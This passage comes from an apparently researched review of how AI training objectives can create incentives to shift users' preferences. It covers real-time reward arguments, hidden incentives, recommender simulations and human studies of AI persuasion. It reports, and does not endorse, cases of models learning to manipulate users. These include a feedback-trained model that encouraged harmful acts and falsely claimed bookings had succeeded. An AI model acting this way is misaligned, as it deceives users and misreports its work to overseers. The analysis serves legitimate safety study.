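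The first act of influence therefore has a reward of −100, because natural Bob still judges it. Every later act has a reward of 100. Over H steps, the total reward is −100 + 100(H − 1) for constant influence and 10H for inaction.

| Horizon (H) | Inaction, real-time reward | Constant influence, real-time reward | Constant influence, as natural Bob judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
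| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | −400 |

Once the horizon reaches three steps, the only optimal policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, so the objective creates an influence incentive. Mixed policies do no better. Waiting before converting him replaces a step worth 100 with one worth 10, and stopping after converting him yields −100 because he now misses his conspiracy theories. Natural Bob rates the optimal policy lower as the horizon grows (last column), but his opinion enters the real-time reward only once.

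A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the result. If he scored exposure at −1,000, influencing him would become worthwhile from the thirteenth step instead of the third. A defender of real-time reward could reply that his score should reflect how long the conversion will last, so he would object more strongly over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could inflate his scores in the same way, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

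The defender could also accept that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one. This position is consistent, but it assumes that Bob's scores before and after the change measure the same thing on the same scale, and that a person's good is the sum of such scores over time. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The scores in the example are also supposed to be what a reward-learning method would get by asking Bob in each state, and such a method doesn't guarantee that a score of 100 represents the same amount of good in both states.

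The inaction rewards come from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100, and energized Diana scores it at +100. Every number is the same as in Bob's problem, so no objective that uses only the model's numbers can treat the two cases differently. Yet many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. The difference must lie in something the model leaves out, such as how the change came about or which of the two selves is thinking clearly.

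### A sufficient condition for influence

Bob's arithmetic follows a more general pattern. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for problems with two reward functions, one for the person's original cognitive state, θ<sub>A</sub>, and one for a changed state, θ<sub>B</sub>. There are finitely many states and actions, and taking a given action in a given state always has the same outcome. The person moves to θ<sub>B</sub> only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state, and they can never move back.

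Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, from following π when the world starts in s and the person in θ. Let s<sub>0</sub> be the initial state, s′ the state just after the influence action, and Π<sub>A</sub> the set of policies that never change the person. Then, in what Carroll and colleagues call Theorem 1, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon if some policy π satisfies

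r̄(π, s′, θ<sub>B</sub>) − max<sub>π′ ∈ Π<sub>A</sub></sub> r̄(π′, s<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>A</sub>) > ε,

where ε is a positive number. In words, the AI must be able to earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one.

This is because changing the person causes a fixed loss, such as the effort of persuasion and the reward missed in the meantime, whereas the gain recurs at every step. A gain of 0.01 per step makes up for a loss of 100 after about 10,000 steps. The theorem does not quite cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the average reward per step would be 10 before conversion and 100 after it, a gap of 90.

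The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it does not specify in general how long the horizon must be. It does not apply when the changed person would be no easier to satisfy. The change need not be harmful, deceptive or even unwelcome, and one that made the person both wiser and easier to please would also meet the condition. The theorem therefore identifies cases where real-time reward favors a change, but it gives no reason to think the change is good or bad.

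### Why a short horizon is not a safe one

An obvious response to the theorem is to keep the horizon short, but researchers have disagreed about whether this works. Carroll and colleagues trace the disagreement to three effects that can occur together.

Shortening the horizon makes some influence impossible. If it takes twenty conversations to wear down a conviction, a system that trains on episodes of ten conversations cannot finish doing so in training, and so cannot learn there that it increases reward. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for the gains from any remaining influence to make up for the reward lost in exerting it. A system with a horizon of two steps can convert Bob, but doing so would not increase its total reward over those two steps.

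The remaining effect works the other way, because a system with a short horizon ignores losses that come later. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with clickbait, which gets more engagement than news at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose a trusting reader gives a news story a reward of 5 and a clickbait story a reward of 8, but after one piece of clickbait gives every later story a reward of 1. A system that considers one story at a time chooses clickbait immediately, and over ten stories it earns 8 + 9 = 17. A system that plans all ten together serves nine news stories and then one piece of clickbait, for a total of 53. It waits until the end because the reader's disappointment then has no later stories to affect.

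The short-sighted system changes the reader without gaining from the change. It chooses clickbait for the 8 points, and the reader's disillusionment is a side effect beyond its horizon. A system that ignores the future has no incentive to invest in changing people, but also none to avoid damaging them. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

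Longer horizons help with clickbait because disillusioned readers eventually click less, which lowers the reward. Converted Bob never becomes dissatisfied, so a longer horizon only increases the reward for converting him. Extending the horizon can therefore correct influence that people come to regret in a way the system measures, but not influence that leaves them content. Between these simple cases, no reliable rule predicts the effect of a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct examples in which one form of influence switches between optimal and not optimal any number of times as the horizon grows.

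### Incentives that a training method can uncover

Designers may also find it harder than they expect to make a system short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by making them easier to predict.

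Some of these shifts are welcome. For example, when a driver brakes in response to a collision warning, the warning's prediction becomes false. Krueger and colleagues worry about shifts that improve the score in ways the designers did not intend. They built two very simple tests to see which learning algorithms would improve their scores this way.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. However, a prediction above 0.5 for one number makes the other number exactly zero on the next round. Under squared error, a prediction just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the expected error on the next round. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a larger error now to make the next round easier to predict.

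The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure, even though it earns more over time, because it shows that the agent is responding to effects on its future that its designers meant it to ignore.

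Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners often failed when the population was large, although their individual objectives were as short-sighted as before. A learner that happens to have cooperated has better conditions later, so it scores well and gets copied. The outer loop thus selects for long-term effects that no individual learner is optimized to produce.

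Failures also occurred without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, was set to maximize only immediate reward, yet it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its previous move, so its experience consists mostly of defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. In that sample, cooperating can look at least as good as defecting, even though defecting would earn more in any given round.

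Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its future conditions, the next learner gets the benefit. The remedy brought failures in both tests close to the level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and very frequent copying, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

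The remedy did not work in their larger simulation of a news service. In that simulation, showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and people use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the accuracy of click predictions faster than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with the population-based method caused more change only once accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the opportunity to change their users.

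The researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so it provides no evidence about how real readers respond to news. It does show that an apparently harmless change of training method can increase a system's effect on its users while the performance measure stays the same. The simulation also separates two effects that look alike in an accuracy score. A service can change what its readers like, or it can drive away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Only the first could be a genuine preference change, because the second can happen without anyone's wants changing.

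### Incentive, intention and learned behavior

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive as a property of an objective in a particular environment, so one cannot infer from it what goes on inside an AI system. In their example, an objective rewards a policy only for being as random as possible. If random actions happen to alter someone's reward function, every optimal policy influences that person. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive even though it does not depend on the person's preferences.

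Other researchers define incentives more narrowly, saying that one exists only if the agent could do better by controlling the person's preferences directly. Under that definition, the random policy has no incentive, and its influence is an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can be just as harmful, as clickbait illustrates. Their definition also includes cases where the agent gains nothing from the change in preferences itself. Bob's case meets the narrower definition too, because the change in his preferences raises the system's score.

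Neither definition requires intent. A system that converts Bob might represent his beliefs and plan to change them, or it might only have learned that one sequence of recommendations gets more clicks. The distinction matters for assigning blame and predicting what the system would do in new circumstances, but the effect on Bob could be the same.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a trained system acts on it. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would tend to find that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small or has trained too briefly, or by chance.

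Bob's case shows how this could happen. Suppose a system with a horizon of three steps starts out doing nothing, except that it shows Bob a conspiracy theory at random on one step in twenty. It will show him two in a row only about once in 400 pairs of steps. Until it does, it has only observed a reward of −100 from showing him one, so it will probably learn to avoid them. A developer who inspected the system at that stage would see it leave Bob alone, although the only optimal policy is to convert him. Longer training or better exploration could reverse this behavior without any change to the objective.

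Hiding an incentive can still be a reasonable safeguard if designers know what keeps it hidden. Krueger and colleagues prefer this in many cases to rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, because a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Such a system may still change people by accident, so designers still need to measure its effect.

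## Evidence that AI systems shift what people want

For an influence incentive to produce a lasting change in people, training must produce a way of influencing them that works on real people as well as simulated ones. The effect must also outlast the conversation and change what people want, not only what they believe or how they answer a question. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Studies of training have relied on simulated people, while many studies of real people have used systems instructed to persuade.

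### Recommenders that train on simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which predates the work on DR-MDPs, simulates a recommender whose users' tastes respond to what it shows them. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and the user values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one according to a standard noisy-choice model. The user then shifts somewhat toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, weighing what they like now against what they expect to see in future. A recommender that keeps offering one kind of item can therefore make users like that kind more.

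The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. They trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step only, and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximize it over the whole sequence. Both concentrated users' tastes in one region, but the second did so much more strongly.

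To limit such shifts, the researchers also scored the items each user chose by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which served as an approximate inaction baseline. The penalty method adds both scores to the engagement that the recommender maximizes, so the recommender loses reward if it leads users to items that they would not otherwise have valued.

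| Training objective | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, current step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Engagement, whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty, current step | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| With penalty, whole sequence | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead without a penalty produced the most engagement, but the chosen items scored below zero on both of the other measures. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and made both of the other scores clearly positive. The researchers judged the result by the same three scores they had trained the system to maximize, so it is not independent evidence that the penalty helped users. Random recommendations also moved users' tastes in the simulation, in the opposite direction, so they are not a neutral standard. The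 method would also penalize a recommender for helping someone find a lasting new interest, and the researchers accept that it will sometimes penalize harmless systems.

Outside a simulation, designers can't observe users' tastes directly and would have to estimate them from past choices. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this and used it to simulate users for new recommenders. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, which was trained without a penalty. The estimated sum of that recommender's three scores was 7.17, while the true sum was 3.36. For the penalized recommender, the estimate was close (15.15 against 15.52). The model also relied on an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices. A somewhat wrong rule did little harm in the simulation, but with real users, designers couldn't check the estimates against true tastes, and the model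 could wrongly count pressure as a change of taste, as in the jazz example.

The researchers say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like this. Their result shows that training for engagement can find ways to change users that increase engagement, if such ways exist. It does not show how often they exist with real users.

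*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses simpler users and a more specific mechanism. Its simulated recommender offers 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Users' preferences change by a single rule, loosely based on studies of social media. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

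Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning, with engagement as the reward. With users on the left, it learned to test their reactions for about the first quarter of the sequence, show them mainly right-wing articles for the second quarter, and show them left-wing ones for the rest. For a strong-left user, each right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, but it can raise the expected clicks on each later left-wing article by up to 0.35. The recommender did the reverse with users on the right. It showed centrists what they already liked, because nothing it could show them would have changed their tastes.

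Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define it by comparing the recommender with one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The result depends entirely on the polarization rule, since without it the recommender would have nothing to exploit. Exploiting the rule also earned little extra reward. A simple policy that recommended at random for the first third of the sequence, then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned about as much. Yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy, so a designer could not rule out tampering just because it would add little reward.

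### Language models that train on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied conversation instead of recommendations. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

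Within a few rounds, the model had learned to get approval in harmful ways. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told users it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed. When users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks, and those users became much more likely to try it.

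The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behavior, so they also tested a case where few users did. In therapy-like conversations where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from clues about their character and behaved well with the rest. It scored no worse after this training on standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

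Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. In the therapy-like conversations, adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the booking conversations, the researchers had another model remove harmful examples from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

These experiments offer little evidence of genuine preference change, even in simulated people. The model learned to influence users' approval, which can rise without any change in what they want. The therapy users already wanted what the model encouraged, and the booking users only acquired a false belief about their tickets. The undecided users come closest to showing a change in preferences, but the researchers had specified that anyone who tried the harmful activity would enjoy it and might then rate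 the model more highly, a setup they call unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such a model. They point instead to a study by Wen and co-authors in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. This study extends the evidence about training to real people, although the change was in their judgment of whether an answer was correct.

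Some later work uses idealized users to study related problems. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people whose interests stay fixed but whose engagement misrepresents those interests, such as someone who wants calm music while working but listens longer to a favorite singer. The algorithm keeps serving the distracting music unless they plan far enough ahead when deciding what to engage with. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) cites a simulation by Chandra and co-authors in which even an ideally rational user can gradually come to believe something false. Yao's own account of long-term drift is based on an invented story about an assistant that persuades a tired worker to finish a report, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

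Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, asked which side prevails when a user and an assistant push towards opposite values for ten turns. One language model played a user instructed to favor, for example, security over self-direction. Three other models played the assistant. The researchers steered them towards the same value or the opposite one, and estimated the assistant's values from its internal activity. The side that matched the assistant's original leaning usually prevailed, and effects that looked strong early on often faded or reversed. This is evidence about how well developers can control an assistant's values over a conversation. It cannot show that assistants change people, because the user was a model with fixed instructions and the researchers measured only the assistant's values.

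### People who talk to an agent with a hidden aim

Experiments on real people usually skip the training stage. Instead, researchers write an aim into the system's instructions and measure whether people move towards it.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents. The first was neutral and tried to help them, the second had a hidden aim to steer them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus a set of psychological tactics. Participants considered three hypothetical problems, either about spending money or about handling emotions. For each, they rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the agent, and rated the options again. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

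| Agent | Money: to harmful | Money: to good | Emotions: to harmful | Emotions: to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for harmful switches with the neutral agent. The higher figure would narrow the gap in the money problems but leave it large. Adding psychological tactics did not increase harmful switches further, so the hidden aim alone was enough. Most participants described all three agents as helpful.

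However, participants did not bear the consequences of these choices, and the researchers told them the right answers afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether the shifts would have lasted. It also provides little evidence about what participants wanted, since someone who picks a bad product on bad advice probably still wants a good one.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) made the conversations more like everyday use. Each of 1,035 participants chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some groups the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or beneficial. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

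The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation on these conversations, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the shift directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. Developers therefore cannot rely on counting manipulative tactics in a system's replies to measure how much it influences people.

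Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a defense against manipulation on 488 people who sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the agent's third reply to warn that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labeled the tactics in the agent's replies, and users could open an explanation of how each tactic worked and what hidden aim it might serve. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

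Because assignment was random, the gap between the groups is good evidence that the disclosures had an effect. The 15.3 points are harder to interpret, because no group talked to an ordinary assistant. Participants also chose from topics they had rated low for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. Some of the reduction may have occurred because participants who had read a warning about manipulation were reluctant to report changing their minds. Confidence in the final answer rose by about 11 points in both groups.

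DISARM also took its labels from the agent's own plan for each reply, information that a real product would lack. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. Even when users saw accurate labels, they offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%.

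### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people wrote with an assistant that favored one side of a debate. Afterwards, the writers' own attitudes leaned toward that side. Most of them did not notice the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. DISARM's better result may mean that pointing out a tactic as it happens works where a general warning fails, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

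Rahman and colleagues tested whether an assistant would influence people's values without being given a side to favor. In each of three phases, 200 US participants read a real dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote a reply, and completed a questionnaire about their own values. In the middle phase, three groups first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to support people's reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating any values. A control group instead read a fixed set of considerations the researchers had compiled from the same models.

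The questionnaire measures how much weight people give to personal aims, such as their own success, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. After the conversations, all three AI groups gave more weight to personal aims than the control group, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, which involved no AI, the differences had shrunk almost to zero. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted.

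Since the control group also read AI-generated text, the experiment measures the effect of having a conversation, not of AI advice in general. Participants wrote their reply before completing the questionnaire, so writing down ideas from the conversation may have contributed to the shift.

The reason priorities moved in this direction is unclear. Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power. If the models were passing on their own values, they should favor power, but Liscio and colleagues found that the models they tested favored universalism over power. They tested different models and measured values in a different way, so their finding is only weak evidence against that explanation.

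Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a particular judgment from a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes only over years. Their results suggest that a conversation can briefly alter the active values. In DR-MDP terms, this is a change in the person's cognitive state that need not be a genuine preference change. It could still affect a decision made immediately afterwards, such as whether to accept a job in another city.

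The near-zero result at the end does not rule out a small lasting effect. A simple comparison between two groups of 50 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers makes the comparison more sensitive, but a study of this size could easily miss a lasting shift of 0.1.

### How long the shifts last

Other shifts have lasted longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the initial rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. They discussed four other acts with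 a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

Of the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, 26 had given a low rating that the chatbot tried to raise. Their average rating for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control acts did not change significantly.

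Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. The effect is also hard to separate from regression to the mean. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move in those directions anyway when people answer again. The control ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale, so their stability does not show how extreme ratings would have changed without the chatbot. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation.

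The evidence that people's values changed is weaker than the evidence that their ratings did. Participants rated the same acts each time, so they could have remembered their second answers and repeated them later. The effects on how severely they would punish the wrongdoer were also inconsistent. A small overall effect had disappeared after two weeks, although at that point people favored harsher punishment for acts the chatbot had portrayed as worse. The chatbot had argued only about immorality, which may explain why the effects on punishment were inconsistent. But a general change in moral values would probably have affected punishment more consistently.

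This shift may have lasted longer than the one that faded within one task because the studies measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked people again about the specific cases a chatbot had argued about. A person can remember such an argument for weeks and keep the same opinion of the case without changing any general priority. Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities and gave people a new dilemma each time.

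Rahman and colleagues cite research in which conversations with language models durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Deliberate attempts to change general values may also have lasting effects. In one experiment they cite, a 30-minute intervention aimed at particular values still had detectable effects four weeks later. An assistant with a consistent aim might therefore have a more lasting effect on values than the neutral assistant did.

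### From beliefs to attachments

Studies of repeated use come closer to measuring wants because they can track whether people begin to desire an AI system's company or advice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, so single-session experiments would miss it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned people to assistants that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. The study set the degree with a steering vector, a pattern that can be added to the model's internal activity at different strengths or subtracted from it. Assistants that sought a relationship increased every measure of attachment, and the effect was largest at moderate strength.

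Over a month, people in all groups became more distressed at the thought of losing the assistant, by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week. This increase was 0.61 points a week larger for each additional unit of steering toward relationship-seeking. The randomized comparison is evidence that relationship-seeking caused the extra increase, but it cannot explain the increase that all groups shared, which might come from using any assistant regularly. Over the same month, people's ratings of the relationship's quality declined. People could therefore find an assistant harder to give up while enjoying it less, which a measure of satisfaction alone would not detect.

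Wanting to keep an assistant is closer to a genuine preference than a belief about investing is. But the person may have always wanted company and found another source of it, or the assistant may have created a new want for its company. Measures of attachment during use cannot distinguish these cases. This is the same problem as telling discovery from habit in the jazz example.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, an AI that challenged them, a neutral AI, or no AI. Those in the AI groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks. The main finding was that, over time, the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less rewarding. Each week the researchers also measured how much participants preferred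 AI to humans for personal advice.

Of these experiments, this one is best suited to detecting a change that an assistant causes in someone's preferences. It is large, includes a group without AI, and measures what people find satisfying and whom they would rather turn to. The comparison between the sycophantic and neutral AI groups is particularly useful because people in both spent their sessions talking about personal problems. The group without AI had no task between its first and last surveys, so it differed from the sycophantic group in more than one way.

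Even so, people might prefer AI advice more strongly because their beliefs have changed, just as Alice might request fast food because hers have. They could still want understanding and honest advice but think, perhaps wrongly, that other people are a worse source of them.

### Connecting training to a lasting change

The evidence that training affects what people want is strongest for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues cite studies showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and some evidence that RLHF contributes to this. The three-week trial tested how sycophancy affects people, but it compared assistants that behaved differently rather than assistants trained on different signals. None of the experiments on people randomly assigned them to two versions of an assistant that differed only in training signal and compared what the groups wanted afterwards.

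The experiments also don't show whether changing people increases a system's reward, as converting Bob did. The studies of real people measured how far they shifted, but not whether those who shifted then clicked more, gave better ratings or came back more often. If they didn't, the shift would be a side effect, like the reader's disillusionment with clickbait.

The evidence on how long these shifts last is also limited. A two-week follow-up of moral judgments cannot show how much of a shift will remain after a year, and measurements during a month of regular use cannot show how much would remain after people stopped. Most comparison groups also interacted with some other AI system, so those comparisons do not show how people's preferences would have changed without AI.

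A single experiment could in principle cover all these links. Researchers would train one assistant on users' approval and another on a signal that users could not influence, assign people to one of them or to neither, and measure what people want before, during and long after use. Training an assistant on the approval of real people might harm some of them, which is one reason Williams and colleagues used simulations. The experiment would also need many participants. A simple comparison needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and about 1,600 in each group for a difference of 0.1, which could still matter across a large population of users.

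## Satisfying preferences and enhancing them in welfare economics

Measuring how much an assistant changes what people want would not show whether the change leaves them better off. Economists face the same question about advertising, schooling and public policy, which also change people's wants. Most of their tools are for judging preference satisfaction, in which the world changes to fit a person's wants. They work poorly for judging preference enhancement, in which the wants themselves change.

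### Why economists ask what people prefer

An economist can recommend a new bus route because passengers would pay more for it than it costs, without deciding whether buses are good for people. Economists defer to people's preferences in this way partly because people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and partly because a government that imposed its own idea of a good life would lack legitimacy. They also trust choices more than stated opinions, because people have to live with what they choose.

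Von Weizsäcker adds an argument from freedom. A secret ballot counts no matter what led the voter to cast it, and he thinks a free society should treat other choices the same way. On this view, economists should accept preferences without asking what caused them. This spares people from justifying their tastes, but it also hides the influence of anyone who shaped those tastes.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend the weaker position that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them if they are looking after their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. They deny that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, since people do not always act in their own interest, and false beliefs can make them want what is worse for them.

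Either way, the method works best when the policy being judged doesn't change people's tastes. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* gives the example of policies that reduce meat consumption, which could lower welfare if people have a strong and unchanging taste for meat. If people come to like what they eat instead, the loss shrinks, and someone has to decide whether to count that as a benefit of the policy. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) argue that policies that change preferences can also alter the cost of cutting emissions, and therefore the best rate for a carbon tax.

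### Two states and no neutral judge

In 2007 the city of Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its center to cars. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (Politics, Philosophy & Economics, 2026) recounts that many residents opposed the closure beforehand, but that it was very popular once in place. Perhaps residents had wrongly feared that shops would close, in which case their later preference was better informed and should count. Or perhaps they simply preferred whichever arrangement they were used to.

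The second possibility is an example of what von Weizsäcker calls the changing measuring rod, or the comparability problem. People who are used to A prefer A to B, but once they are used to B, they prefer B to A. If we judge the change by the residents' earlier tastes, the city should never make it. If we judge it by their later tastes, the change is justified, but so would be changing back. Von Weizsäcker considers whether the right advice is then to keep the current situation, whatever it is, and replies that economists have always wanted to recommend reforms.

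Measuring utility does not solve the problem. In standard theory, utility numbers only record the order in which a person ranks things, so multiplying them all by 100 would change nothing. A score of 7 under old tastes therefore cannot be compared with a score of 9 under new ones. Let U(x, q) be the utility of goods x to someone with tastes q. As both change over time, utility changes at the rate

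dU/dt = Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂U/∂x<sub>i</sub>)(dx<sub>i</sub>/dt) + Σ<sub>j</sub> (∂U/∂q<sub>j</sub>)(dq<sub>j</sub>/dt).

The sum over i is the effect of having different goods, judged by present tastes. The sum over j is the effect of having different tastes. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, measures improvement by the first effect alone and calls the total of the two economically meaningless. Real-time reward, the objective that favored converting Bob, depends on the kind of comparison von Weizsäcker rules out. His own solution follows a person through a series of changes that are each welcome at the time.

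### From four wants in ten to four in four

"Enhancing" preferences can mean making them easier to satisfy or making them better by some standard. The standard might be what the person would prefer if better informed, what they think they should want, or an account of how people develop well. These meanings can diverge widely.

Suppose Ruth wants ten things and has four of them, including good health and a job she likes. The other six include learning the piano, living near her sister and making new friends. After a year of conversations with a soothing assistant, she no longer wants those six, and nothing else in her life has changed.

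The share of her wants that are satisfied has risen from 40% to 100%, but only if the first year is judged by her original ten wants and the second by the four that remain. If the same wants are used for both years, nothing has improved, since she had four of the original ten and all of the remaining four in each year. Anyone who accepts that satisfaction can't be compared across different tastes has no reason to call this a gain.

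Someone who thinks that frustrated wants are bad in themselves would disagree, because Ruth had six of them and now has none. This view has some appeal, since giving up an impossible wish can be a relief. But it also favors removing wants that Ruth could have fulfilled, if removing them takes fewer resources than fulfilling them.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) contrasts preference-based theories with mental-state theories and objective lists. If welfare depends on how a person feels, Ruth is better off as long as the unmet wants were making her unhappy. Asking her how satisfied she is might not settle this. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions shape the aspirations people judge their lives against. Ruth could report more satisfaction because she now judges the same life by a lower standard.

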